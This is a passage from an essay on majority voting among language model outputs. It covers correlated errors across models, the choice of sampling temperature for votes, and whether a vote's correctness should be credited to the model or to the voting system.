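Different models can also make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so by the formula their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On a second set of sentences, the majority did worse than the best model, at 77.7% against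 84.2%. However, the right answer in these tests is whatever most of 100 people chose, and people often disagree about these items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings.

The result is similar on a test with more clear-cut answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions. They ended up split two to one on 686, and the minority model was right on 175 of those, about a quarter.

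The minority is right often enough that its answers shouldn't be ignored, but not often enough to follow by default. He et al. trained a small classifier on the debate records to decide when to overturn the majority, and 81.2% of its changes that affected correctness were improvements. When they asked another language model to decide instead, accuracy fell.

### The temperature for voting

Voting removes some of the randomness that temperature adds, so the best temperature for a vote may differ from the best one for a single answer. If the answer is one token long, temperature doesn't change which token is most probable, so a large enough vote returns the same answer as greedy decoding at any temperature. When the model reasons first, temperature changes the probabilities of the reasoning texts and so can change which answer wins. Greedy decoding follows only one of these texts, which may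 lead to an answer that most of the others don't reach.

Huang, Xia and Kong (*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, 2026) sampled GPT-4o mini 20 times on each of 500 maths questions, at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. Temperature 0 was slightly better for a single answer, and higher temperatures were better for votes among three or five answers. Du, Yang and Welleck (*Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, 2025) found that the best temperature for a small Mistral model rose with the number of samples. They suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models trained on the task at hand, though the models they tested were small and are now old.

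There is little evidence for stronger models. In Nitarach (2026), *Model Capability Dominates*, votes over eight attempts by GPT-OSS-120B solved an average of 39.3 of 50 olympiad problems at temperature 1. The scores at 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 were 38, 40 and 37. Nitarach concludes that 1 is best, but the 21 runs at that temperature ranged from 34 to 42, so the other scores are within chance variation. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) reports that changing the temperature rarely changes a vote's final answer.

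### Whose rationality an aggregate shows

When a majority vote correctly answers a question that a single sample would probably have got wrong, we can credit either the model or the larger system that also includes the voting rule.

The case for crediting the model with the majority answer is that a vote adds no knowledge. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) defines the majority answer as the one with the highest total probability over all the reasoning texts that lead to it. The weights, the prompt and the temperature determine this answer before any sampling, and counting votes is a way to find out what it is. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) similarly holds that agreement among samples reflects the belief of the model they share. On this view, the model deserves credit just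 as a person does who adds up a column of figures five times and trusts the most common total.

The comparison supports the model less than it first appears to. The person decides to check the sum and remembers the result. A vote leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next conversation may return the losing answer. The outcome can also depend on the voting rule. With the same samples in the lawsuit, the plaintiff wins if the firm votes on the premises and loses if it votes on the conclusion. If the vote reveals what the model believes, we need to know which verdict is the model's own, and the samples don't determine that.

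The case for crediting the system draws on *Group Agency* (2011), where List and Pettit argue that a court or a company can have judgments of its own. A court that votes on the premises may reach a verdict that most of its judges reject, so the judges' views of the verdict don't by themselves determine the court's. For List and Pettit, an agent represents the world, has aims, and acts on both. To do this reliably, a group must keep its judgments coherent over time, for instance by checking each new vote against earlier decisions and revising one or the other when they clash.

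By this standard, most voting systems are poor candidates. They have properties that no sample has, including the inconsistency in the lawsuit. But a system that votes on each question separately never compares its verdicts, so it has no way to detect contradictions between them. A system that recorded and reconsidered its verdicts would be a better candidate, even with the same model inside it.

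One objection is that judges are people who hold beliefs before the court sits, whereas samples are outputs. Its strength depends on what counts as the believer. If each conversation is a separate believer, five samples are like a jury whose members had identical educations. If the weights are the believer, all the votes come from one believer, which is a group only metaphorically. Kohli's panel of nine models is easier to classify as a group, since its verdicts can't all belong to a single set of weights.

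One can often avoid the general question by applying a different rule to the same samples. The contradiction in the lawsuit disappears when the firm votes only on the premises, so it comes from voting on every question separately. The medians that add up to 0.9 are the same kind of case. In 57% of Ma and Zhang's wrong votes, none of the 16 samples had the right answer. No way of choosing among the samples would have helped, so those errors come from the model, at least with that prompt and temperature.

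The remaining 43% are harder to assign. The model produced the right answer, but it produced a wrong one more often. Althoubi failed to improve on plain voting, which suggests that a better rule isn't easy to find.

The same test applies when crediting a model with coherence. If every sample gives coherent probabilities, the coherence of their mean comes from the model. If a researcher instead calculates the probability of dry weather from the model's answer about rain, the coherence comes from the researcher's rule.
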